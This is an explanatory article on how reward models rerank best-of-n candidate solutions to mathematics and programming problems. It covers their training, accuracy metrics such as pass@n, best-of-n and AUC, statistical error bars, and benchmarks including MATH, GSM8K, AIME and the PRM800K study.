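# Benchmarks for reward models and best-of-n reranking of code and mathematics solutions

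## What is a reward model, and what does best-of-n reranking ask of it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score, without seeing the correct answer. In best-of-n reranking, one of its main uses, a language model (the generator) writes n solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the solution with the highest score. Researchers test this mostly on competition mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check whether the chosen solution is right.

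A problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, illustrates the task. Contestants had to find the sum of all integer bases b > 9 for which 17_b divides 97_b. In ordinary notation, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 divides 9b + 7 only when it also divides 56. The divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56, so the bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70. A model's solution in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) uses this method, and *Atlas* (2026) lists 70 as the reference answer.

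*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) prints two solutions to this problem by language models. Both call the quotient k, rewrite the condition as b = 7(k − 1)/(9 − k), and try values of k in turn. One stops at k = 7, where b = 21, and answers 21. The other continues to k = 8, finds b = 49 as well, and answers 70. We can add two invented solutions to make a pool of four candidates. One also stops at 21, and the other adds the divisors 28 and 56 instead of the bases and answers 84. Only 70 is correct, so a random draw picks the right solution a quarter of the time, and the most common answer, 21, is wrong.

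A reward model has to rank the solution that answers 70 first, using only the text. This is difficult because the solution that stops at 21 contains no false algebra until it omits a base and declares 21 the only one. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to compare solutions, and when they showed it the two real solutions, it chose the correct one and identified the missing base.

### How developers train a reward model

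Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start from a language model and attach a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They collect pairs of answers to the same problem, one preferred ("chosen") and one rejected. For chat, people usually choose the preferred answer. For problems with a definite answer, developers can use correctness instead. Xu and colleagues, for example, sampled 20 responses to each training question and paired those that ended in the right answer with those that did not.

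The training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here x is the problem, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, and the sign ≻ means "is preferable to". The score that the reward model gives to answer y on problem x is r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The letter e is the base of natural logarithms, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

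$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both answers get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the next update strongly pushes its score up relative to the other answer's.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a problem does not change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A score of 3.1 has no fixed meaning, and this training does not set a score above which a solution counts as correct. This is not a problem for best-of-n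 reranking, which only compares candidates for the same problem. A system that had to decide whether any of its candidates was good enough to show to a user would need more than these scores.

### The selectors that benchmarks compare

A reward model trained on pairs is one of several methods for choosing from a pool of candidate solutions. Benchmarks usually compare some of the following.

| Selector | How it turns a candidate pool into a choice |
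|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | It gives each complete solution one score, and the highest score wins. |
| Process reward model | It scores every step, a fixed rule combines the step scores into one number per solution, and the highest number wins. |
| LLM judge | A language model compares solutions in pairs or grades them one by one, in words, and the solution with the most wins or the best grade is kept. |
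| Generated tests | A model writes tests, a computer runs every candidate program on them, and the program that passes the largest share wins. |
| Majority vote | A simple count finds the final answer that most candidates share, with no reward model at all. |

Writers use these names differently. Lambert reserves "outcome reward model" for a narrower design that dates back to 2021 experiments on grade-school word problems. In this design, developers label each solution right or wrong individually instead of in pairs, and the model predicts at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the solution will end correctly. The benchmark literature mostly uses the term for anything that scores a finished solution, including Bradley–Terry models, and this sense is more useful for reranking.

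The score a process reward model gives a whole solution depends on how the step scores are combined. Lambert mentions the mean, the minimum, and a weighted sum that favours later steps. With the minimum, one bad step gives the whole solution a low score, while with the mean, many sound steps can outweigh a bad one. In the AIME example, only the last step is bad, so it would barely lower the mean.

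Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found no existing LLM judge that could rank many responses at once. For their benchmark, JETTS, they had the judge compare every pair of responses, which takes 45 comparisons for ten candidates. Grading each solution from 1 to 5 takes less compute, but several candidates often tie for first place. Xu and colleagues report that on hard reasoning problems a judge's preference often changes when the same two solutions swap order, which they take as a sign of guessing.

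Majority voting needs short answers that a program can match, such as 21 or 70. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the nearest equivalent for code is agreement in behaviour. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) lists examples such as MBR-Exec, which picks a program because its outputs agree with those of the others. Weighted voting, covered in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), combines votes with a verifier's scores. Suppose the scores of candidates with the same answer are added up, and the two solutions that stop at 21 score 0.4 each. Their total of 0.8 beats a correct solution with a score of 0.7, which would have won if each solution were judged by its own score.

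A fair comparison gives every selector the same candidates. *CoBa* (2026) does this by applying an answer-frequency vote and an outcome judge to the same 16 solutions per problem, with a step evaluator as an auxiliary on part of the pool. Most of these selectors assess each candidate separately. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) introduces one that processes the whole pool together, and reports better selection than strong baselines that score each solution separately. The gain seems plausible because it is much easier to see that a solution omits base 49 when it is next to one that includes it.

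### Solving, recognising, and deciding who was right

Three things must happen for a reranking system to get a problem right. The generator must produce at least one correct solution, the reward model must give a correct solution the highest score, and the benchmark's checker must mark that solution as correct. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a reference answer; for code, it runs the program on the benchmark's test suite.

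If all four candidates had answered 21, the error would be the generator's, because no reward model could have selected a correct solution. If the pool contained the correct answer, 70, but the reward model scored 84 higher, the error would be the reward model's. If the answer key mistakenly listed 71, choosing 70 would count as an error even though the generator had produced the correct answer and the reward model had selected it.

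The term "verifier" adds to the confusion because it can mean either the selector or the checker. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) defines a verifier as a rule for selecting among candidates and tests rules of different strengths. The weakest accepts everything, and three artificial ones reject roughly 25, 50 and 75 per cent of wrong programs. The strongest uses all of the benchmark's public and private tests, which also decide final correctness. Comparing these rules is a sensible way to study how much the strength of selection matters, but the strongest one is the checker itself, which no reward model has access to.

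When selection relies on generated tests, the reward model's errors can be divided further. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates three causes of a failed selection. First, the pool may contain no correct program, in which case the generator needs improving. Second, the pool may contain a correct program, but the generated tests give identical results for it and some wrong program. No rule based on those results could tell the two apart, so the fix is tests that better distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. Third, the tests may separate the programs, but the selection rule uses the results badly, for instance by trusting an incorrect test, and a better rule is needed.

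All reranking rests on the assumption that recognising a correct solution is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) calls this difference the generation–verification gap and notes that much work on self-improvement takes it for granted, although there are documented cases in which models generate better than they verify. Only part of the answer to the AIME problem is easier to check than to produce. Confirming that base 21 works takes one division, 196/28 = 7, but confirming that no base is missing requires the argument about the divisors of 56, which is enough to solve the problem.

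### Two ways of testing a reward model

A comparison test uses right and wrong solutions collected and labelled in advance, and the reward model passes an item if it gives the right solution the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has one right answer and three wrong ones for most items, so guessing succeeds on those items 25 per cent of the time. One mathematics item describes a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer says it is acute and scalene. All three wrong answers say it is obtuse, and two give the reason that 80° is greater than 90°. The researchers checked every mathematics item by hand because automatic extraction of answers proved unreliable.

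Comparison tests also exist for code. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated solutions of varying quality to problems from existing programming benchmarks and ranked them by the share of the benchmark's predefined tests each passed. They then measured how well generated tests and reward models reproduced that ranking.

A reranking test uses responses that a model actually generated. In JETTS, the generator writes ten responses to each problem, one by always taking the most probable next token and nine by random sampling. The judge picks one, and the checker decides whether it is correct. The result depends on the generator as well as the judge. In some pools, the responses are all correct or all wrong, so the judge's choice makes no difference.

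The composition of the candidates also differs. The original RewardBench paired responses from different generators, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a judge can then find the right one through stylistic cues such as formatting. Ten samples from one generator look much more alike. Careful pairing can reduce this problem in comparison tests. In their benchmark, Xu and colleagues drew both responses in a pair from the same model where they could and chose the two closest in length, since judges are known to favour certain lengths.

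Occasional errors also matter more in reranking than in pairwise comparison. Suppose a reward model places a right solution above any given wrong one nine times in ten. With one right and one wrong candidate, it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. With one right candidate and nine wrong ones, it has to get all nine comparisons right, which would happen only about 39 per cent of the time if the errors were independent (0.9 to the ninth power). Real errors cluster, because a right solution with an unusually low score falls below many wrong ones at once, so the true figure would normally be higher, though still well below 90 per cent. The order of the candidates below first place doesn't matter, because best-of-n reranking only needs a correct solution at the top.

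### Why mathematics and code, and what else the scores are for

Reranking tests require grading many solutions. One dataset in JETTS has 1,319 grade-school problems, and with ten responses to each, a single generator produces 13,190 solutions, which would be impractical to grade by hand. A program can compare final answers or run test suites at that scale, and it gives the same verdict every time. Where no such program exists, benchmark makers have to use another language model. JETTS does this for open-ended instructions and even for one mathematics dataset, where GPT-4o compares the solutions with the reference.

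Even in mathematics and code, where a machine can check benchmark answers, a reward model is useful because a person with a new problem has no answer key, and a programmer with a new task often has no complete set of tests. On benchmarks in these fields, researchers can hide the answer from the reward model and still grade its choice. They have to assume that skill on these benchmarks carries over to work without a key, because a reranking score on contest problems cannot confirm it.

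Malik and colleagues describe two ways in which the same reward models also help to train generators. In rejection sampling, developers sample many responses, rank them with a reward model, and train the generator further on the best. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes responses and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, developers now often use the checker's verdict as the reward instead, a method that Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When a reward model does supply the reward, its mistakes have more lasting effects than in reranking, because they change what the generator writes from then on rather than spoiling a single answer.

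## How is reranking scored, and what do the scores mean?

In a reranking test, researchers score every candidate with the reward model and mark it right or wrong with the checker. They usually summarise the results in four accuracy figures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled candidate is correct, which is what a user gets without any selection. Pass@n is the chance that at least one of n candidates is correct. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common final answer among n candidates is right. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of problems on which the candidate with the highest reward score is right.

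No selector can score higher than pass@n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes pass@n as the score of an oracle that knows the benchmark's tests in advance. The paper's programming model, Codex-S, solved 37.7 per cent of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark with one sample per problem. With 100 samples, at least one was correct on 77.5 per cent of the problems. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under Codex-S itself solved 44.5 per cent, a gain of about 7 points, compared with about 40 for perfect selection.

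Majority voting is a more realistic target, since it needs only the samples. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares selectors on eight solutions per problem from one strong generator. Averaged over seven benchmarks, pass@8 was 77.5 per cent and majority voting scored 70.2. Four process reward models in the comparison scored below majority voting, between 66.6 and 69.4, depending on the model and how it combined its step scores.

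### Estimating the figures from one pool

Best-of-n accuracy can be estimated by generating a pool of N candidates once per problem, where N is larger than n, and averaging the result over every possible subset of n. This is less noisy than drawing only n candidates and recording whether the winner is correct, which gives a single 0 or 1 per problem.

For pass@n, suppose that c of the N candidates are correct. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n candidates from the pool, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A subset contains no correct candidate only if all n of its members come from the N − c wrong ones, which happens in C(N − c, n) subsets. Therefore:

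$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Chen and colleagues, who proposed this estimator, used pools of 200 candidates. They warn against the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/N)^n, which treats the draws as if the same candidate could be picked twice and gives estimates that are too low on average. For n = 3 in a pool of six with two correct candidates, it gives 0.70, while the average over all subsets of three is 0.80.

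Best-of-n accuracy needs the order of the candidates as well. Sort them by reward score, highest first. The candidate in position i wins a subset if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Since N − i candidates rank below it, it wins C(N − i, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets. Adding up these chances for the correct candidates gives the expected accuracy:

$$\text{best-of-}n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\frac{\binom{N-i}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

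Here v_i is 1 if the checker accepts the candidate in position i and 0 otherwise. The formula dates from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies it to generated images and adds a rule that gives every candidate in a tied group the group's average verdict, which is equivalent to breaking the tie at random. If the reward model ranks all the correct candidates first, the result equals pass@n.

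Some benchmarks use simulation instead. *AceMath* (2024) averages its best-of-8 results over 100 random seeds, which approximates the formula's exact result. Majority voting has no equally simple formula, because the winner depends on all the answers in the subset, but small pools can be worked out by hand. For the AIME pool from the previous section (21, 21, 84 and the correct 70), majority voting with random tie-breaking scores 0.25 for n = 1 and n = 2, 0.17 for n = 3 and 0 for n = 4. More votes make the result worse here because the most common answer, 21, is wrong.

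The estimators assume that the N candidates are independent draws from the generator for the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises work that breaks this assumption by using the number of test cases for a single program as the number of attempts. The verdicts must also be independent of the scores that chose the winner. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show that grading a winner with the same scores that selected it can overstate its quality, because the candidate may have won through a scoring error in its favour. In mathematics and code, the checker avoids this problem. *WebGPT* (2021), which had to predict human preferences instead of correctness, graded its winners with a second reward model trained on separate data.

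### A pool of six, worked in full

Suppose a pool has six candidates, and only those with the second and third highest reward scores are correct. There are 20 possible subsets of size n = 3. The second-ranked candidate has the highest score in C(4, 2) = 6 of them and the third-ranked in C(3, 2) = 3, so best-of-3 accuracy is 9/20, or 0.45. The same calculation for each n gives the following.

| n | Number of subsets | Won by the second-ranked | Won by the third-ranked | Best-of-n | Pass@n |
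|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The score at n = 1 measures only the generator, because there is just one candidate to select. At n = 2, the reward model raises accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47, so it is better than chance at telling a right solution from a wrong one. At n = 3, the subsets contain more correct solutions on average, but accuracy falls slightly because half of them include the wrong candidate that the model ranks first. At n = 4, the model does no better than a random draw, which would score 0.33 at every n. At n = 5 it does worse than random, and at n = 6 it always fails, although two of the candidates are correct.

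One misplaced candidate causes all of this, which could be bad luck on a single problem. If the average over several hundred problems had the same shape, the reward model would be regularly giving its highest scores to wrong solutions. Reporting only best-of-2 would hide this fault, and reporting only best-of-6 would hide that most of the ranking is good.

### Headroom, and why raw accuracy misleads

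Raw best-of-n accuracy depends heavily on the generator and the problems. In the comparison of process reward models above, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, multiplying its step scores, scored 96.5 per cent on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 49.2 per cent on the much harder OlympiadBench. The ceilings were 97.3 and 62.4 per cent. Most of the 47-point difference therefore comes from what the generator could solve.

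Headroom is pass@n minus pass@1, the most that perfect selection could add to a random choice. Dividing the actual gain by the headroom gives the share of headroom closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{best-of-}n - \text{pass@}1}{\text{pass@}n - \text{pass@}1}$$

The share of headroom closed, meaning the gap between random selection and the ceiling, is 0 for a random selector and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose one reward model raises a weak generator's accuracy from 30 to 45 per cent when the ceiling is 50, and another raises a strong generator's from 70 to 75 per cent when the ceiling is 90. The second ends 30 points higher but closes only a quarter of its headroom, while the first closes three quarters. The selector for Codex-S closed about 17 per cent. In the pool of six, the share falls from 50 per cent at n = 2 to 25, 0, −25 and −50 per cent as n increases.

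A variant takes as its zero point greedy decoding, in which the generator always picks the most probable next token. The resulting solution is often better than a typical random sample. Zhou and colleagues use this variant in JETTS and call it normalised helpfulness:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

The three terms are the accuracy of the judge's choices, of the greedy solutions and of perfect selection. Suppose random samples are right 40 per cent of the time, greedy solutions 46 per cent, and perfect selection would reach 70. A judge that reaches 44 per cent closes 13 per cent of the headroom, yet its h is −0.08. It does better than a random draw but worse than a single greedy solution. A random choice usually has a negative h, and in JETTS it averaged −0.193. The two measures have different zero points, so their figures should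 not be compared with each other.

Neither measure makes results from different generators fully comparable. A stronger generator may make subtler mistakes, so closing half of its headroom may be harder. Sampling settings also affect the scores. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, where the samples are more varied. Headroom calculated from those two best scores would not describe any single pool of samples. Comparisons are safest when the generator, its settings and n are the same.

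### Measures that look at the ranking

Comparison tests need other measures. Researchers often report them for sampled pools as well.

| Measure | What it reports | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | How often a right solution outscores a wrong one | 50% |
| One-against-many accuracy | How often the one right solution outscores all k − 1 wrong ones | 1/k, so 25% for four |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | How well the scores separate right from wrong over all possible thresholds | 0.5 |
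| Rank correlation | How closely the reward order follows the true order of quality, from −1 to 1 | 0 |

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) object in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that a single comparison per problem shows only an isolated case. One-against-many tests are stricter because a single ranking error fails the item (*RMGAP*, 2026). For questions with several valid answers, Malik and colleagues require every right answer to outscore every wrong one, and also give credit when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

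The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of right solutions that score above a cutoff against the share of wrong solutions that do, for every possible cutoff. Within one pool, the area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right solution outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, which is the pairwise accuracy over all right-wrong pairs. Across problems the two can differ, because raw reward scores have no common scale. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, therefore rescale the scores within each pool before computing the area.

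*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is also the best possible selector. When pairwise accuracy is below 100 per cent, it determines selection performance only for two candidates. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the gain from choosing between two candidates instead of taking one. The gain simplifies to p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where p is pass@1 on a given problem and A is the area under the ROC curve. The headroom at n = 2 is p(1 − p), so the reward model closes a share of 2A − 1. In the pool of six, right solutions win 6 of the 8 comparisons with wrong ones, so A is 0.75 and the share is 50 per cent, as before.

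For larger n the top of the ranking matters more and more. Consider a pool of ten right and ten wrong solutions. Reward model A ranks one wrong solution first, then all ten right ones, then the other nine wrong ones. Its pairwise accuracy is 90 per cent. Reward model B ranks five right solutions first, then all ten wrong ones, then the other five right ones. Its pairwise accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The formula for best-of-n accuracy gives:

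| n | Reward model A (90% on pairs) | Reward model B (50% on pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These orderings are extreme, but the principle is general. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at large n depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its left-hand end, where the pass mark is so high that almost no wrong solution passes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that two curves with the same area under them can differ in this region. When the pass mark excludes 90 per cent of wrong cases, 80 per cent of right cases pass on one curve and only 50 per cent on the other. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that with 64 candidates about half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent of the generator's score distribution. A defect confined to that region can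 therefore ruin the selection while barely changing an average over all pairs.

Rank correlation also depends on the whole order. Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure, compares each candidate's position in two rankings. For five programs, swapping the best two gives a coefficient of 0.9, although the wrong program comes first. The coefficient falls to 0 if the best program is correctly ranked first but the other four are in reverse order.

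Real results also show that the scorer that picks the best program most often may not rank the whole set best. Ficek and colleagues compared scorers on five programs per problem. In one benchmark, the reward model Nemotron4-340B-Reward put the best program first on 75.1 per cent of problems, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Tests generated by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did so on 71.4 per cent, but with a correlation of 0.73. The reward model was much worse at recognising the worst program (46 per cent against 75). That weakness is harmless in best-of-n reranking, so the reward model is the better of the two for that purpose. The generated tests could be better for training that depends on grading partly correct programs.

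Improving these measures may also raise the share of problems solved only slightly. In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model further on programs from their own multi-model search system, which raised the reward model's AUC from 73.0 to 79.3 per cent and its rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.51. They then had a reward model choose the final program, instead of taking the last one to pass the public tests. Across five combinations of models and training, this changed the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +2.2 percentage points.

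### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Gains of that size raise the question of chance. A benchmark contains a limited number of problems, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If a selector is right on a share p of M problems, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is:

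$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 9 points on 30 problems and about 2 points on 500. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50 per cent on 30 problems is compatible with a true accuracy from 32 to 68 per cent. On 500 problems, the range is 46 to 54 per cent. *evalci* (2026) notes that even on a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise.

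M has to be the number of problems. Drawing five pairs of solutions from each of 500 problems produces 2,500 comparisons, but the five from one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the estimated standard error too small. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. The mistake seems to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

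Comparing two rerankers on the same pools removes much of the noise. Both face the same problems, and neither can score higher just because its generator happened to write more correct solutions. Miller therefore recommends a paired test, which uses the difference between the two rerankers' scores on each problem instead of comparing their averages.

Suppose two rerankers choose from the same pools on 500 problems. Both are right on 240 and both wrong on 236. On the remaining 24, only the first is right on 18 and only the second on 6. Their accuracies are 51.6 and 49.2 per cent. If an analyst treats the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the 2.4-point gap is 3.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Pairing the results by problem reduces the standard error to just under 1 point. In a sign test, the probability that 24 tosses of a fair coin would split at least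 as unevenly as 18 to 6 is about 2 per cent. The first reranker is probably better, but showing this requires the results for each problem as well as the two accuracies.

Part of the remaining noise comes from the generator, which writes different solutions each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of problems, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired test needs a difference of 11 points to distinguish two typical models, and a paired test needs 8. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points.

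The estimators for pass@n and best-of-n accuracy already do some of this averaging, because they use every subset of n solutions from the pool. The benefit shrinks as n approaches the pool size N, so the last points of a best-of-n curve are the noisiest. At n = N there is only one subset, and each problem again contributes a single 0 or 1. A reliable best-of-64 figure therefore requires a pool of well over 64 solutions.

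## What do competition mathematics problems measure when solutions are reranked?

Researchers rerank solutions on a handful of mathematics problem sets, which range from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. A reward model's choice affects the result only when some candidates are right and others are wrong, so a set tests reward models only if the generator solves some of its problems on some attempts but not others.

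### The problem sets, from easiest to hardest

GSM8K, introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, contains about 8,500 word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and has a numerical answer. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 96/16 = 6. The generator has to interpret the story correctly and avoid arithmetic slips, and the reward model has to detect a slip or a misread quantity in a few short lines. Even a crude reward model can help. Cobbe and colleagues got better results from a large generator with a small reward model than from the reverse, and suspected that the reward model often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

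MATH is considerably harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from US contests, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while AIME problems are level 5. Answers can be numbers, fractions or algebraic expressions. Each solution puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, treating forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal.

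In one MATH problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. The generator has to find the right approach as well as calculate, and the reward model has to judge that approach, because treating the yellow marbles as distinct gives 15 without any arithmetic mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 test problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18. The best language model in their paper solved 6.9 per cent of the test set.

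MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the 5,000-problem MATH test set. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted more training problems, so they moved the other 4,500 into their training data and tested on these 500. The mix of subjects and levels is close to that of the full test set, so MATH-500 is no harder than MATH. It includes some very difficult problems, such as simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3.

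*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) has 8,476 problems in English and Chinese, 6,142 in mathematics and the rest in physics. The name is a little misleading, because only 2,133 of the mathematics problems come from competitions, and the other 4,009 are at the level of the Chinese college entrance examination. Papers that rerank text solutions often use a much smaller selection, such as the 675 mathematics problems in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025).

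An OlympiadBench answer can be a number, an expression, an equation, a tuple or an interval, such as (−∞, −1) ∪ (1, +∞). The checker uses computer algebra to test whether two answers are equivalent. He and colleagues found no accurate automatic way to grade the 1,748 problems that ask for a proof, so they left them out of the main scores. Reranking tests can therefore measure whether a reward model recognises a correct olympiad answer, but not whether it recognises a correct proof, which every IMO problem requires.

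The AIME consists of two papers of 15 problems each year. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes checking simple (*USA*, 2026). In the number-base problem from the first section, which is typical, the generator must cover every case and the reward model must detect when one is missing. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) also uses contests organised by universities, including the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT), and most of these are harder than the AIME. These sets have only 30 or 40 problems each, so one problem changes the score by about 3 percentage points.

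### Step labels against outcome labels in 2023

The study that produced MATH-500 is also the best-known reranking experiment in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a reward model learns more from a label on every step or from one label on the final answer. Earlier work on grade-school problems had found little difference between the two.

Their generator was a version of GPT-4 that wrote one step per line. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because those best exposed its weaknesses. They trained the process reward model on these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. They trained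 the outcome reward model on 100 random solutions per problem, which a program had labelled by checking the final answer.

For the test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. Lightman and colleagues report the following results.

| Selector | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 391 | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 362 | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 348 | 69.6% |

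The process reward model's lead also widened as the number of candidates grew. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, with labels from the large process reward model instead of people. Training on step labels again gave better results, at every amount of training data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than outcome labels from checking the final answer, probably because the large model rejected flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

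Results on fresh exams were less uniform. With 100 candidate solutions per problem, the process reward model solved 53.2 per cent of 84 problems from recent AMC 10 and AMC 12 contests, compared with 49.1 per cent for the outcome reward model and 32.8 per cent for majority vote. On 45 calculus problems from US high-school Advanced Placement exams, the process reward model solved 86.7 per cent, the outcome reward model 68.9 per cent and majority vote 80.0 per cent. The outcome reward model beat majority vote by 16 points on the AMC problems but trailed it by 11 on the calculus problems.

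The errors that the process reward model missed were small and plausible. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob picks from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice gave him, so the answer is 2/6 = 1/3. The model accepted a solution that counted only one matching ball and answered 1/6.

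### Why majority voting is the baseline to beat

Majority voting needs only the sampled solutions, whereas a reward model must also be trained and then run on every candidate. That extra work is worthwhile only if the reward model selects correct answers more often than majority voting does.

The vote works because correct solutions all give the same answer, while wrong solutions can give many different ones. Let p be the probability that a sampled solution gives the right answer, and q the probability that it gives the most common wrong one. With enough samples, the vote will almost certainly pick the right answer if p is greater than q, and a wrong one if p is smaller. The right answer can therefore win without a majority. For example, if p is 0.10 and the wrong solutions split evenly among 18 answers, each wrong answer has a probability of 0.05. Among 1,000 samples, the right answer would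 get about 100 votes and each wrong one about 50, but with only eight samples the result would be largely luck.

A rare correct answer usually loses the vote, however, because some wrong answer is more common. The generator in the 2023 study solved the tan 100° problem in only 0.1 per cent of its attempts, or about two of the 1,860, so three matching wrong solutions would be enough to outvote the correct ones. The process reward model still gave its highest score to a correct solution. Voting also fails when the correct answer is common but a particular mistake is more common, as with the answer 21 in the earlier AIME pool. A reward model can improve on voting in cases like these.

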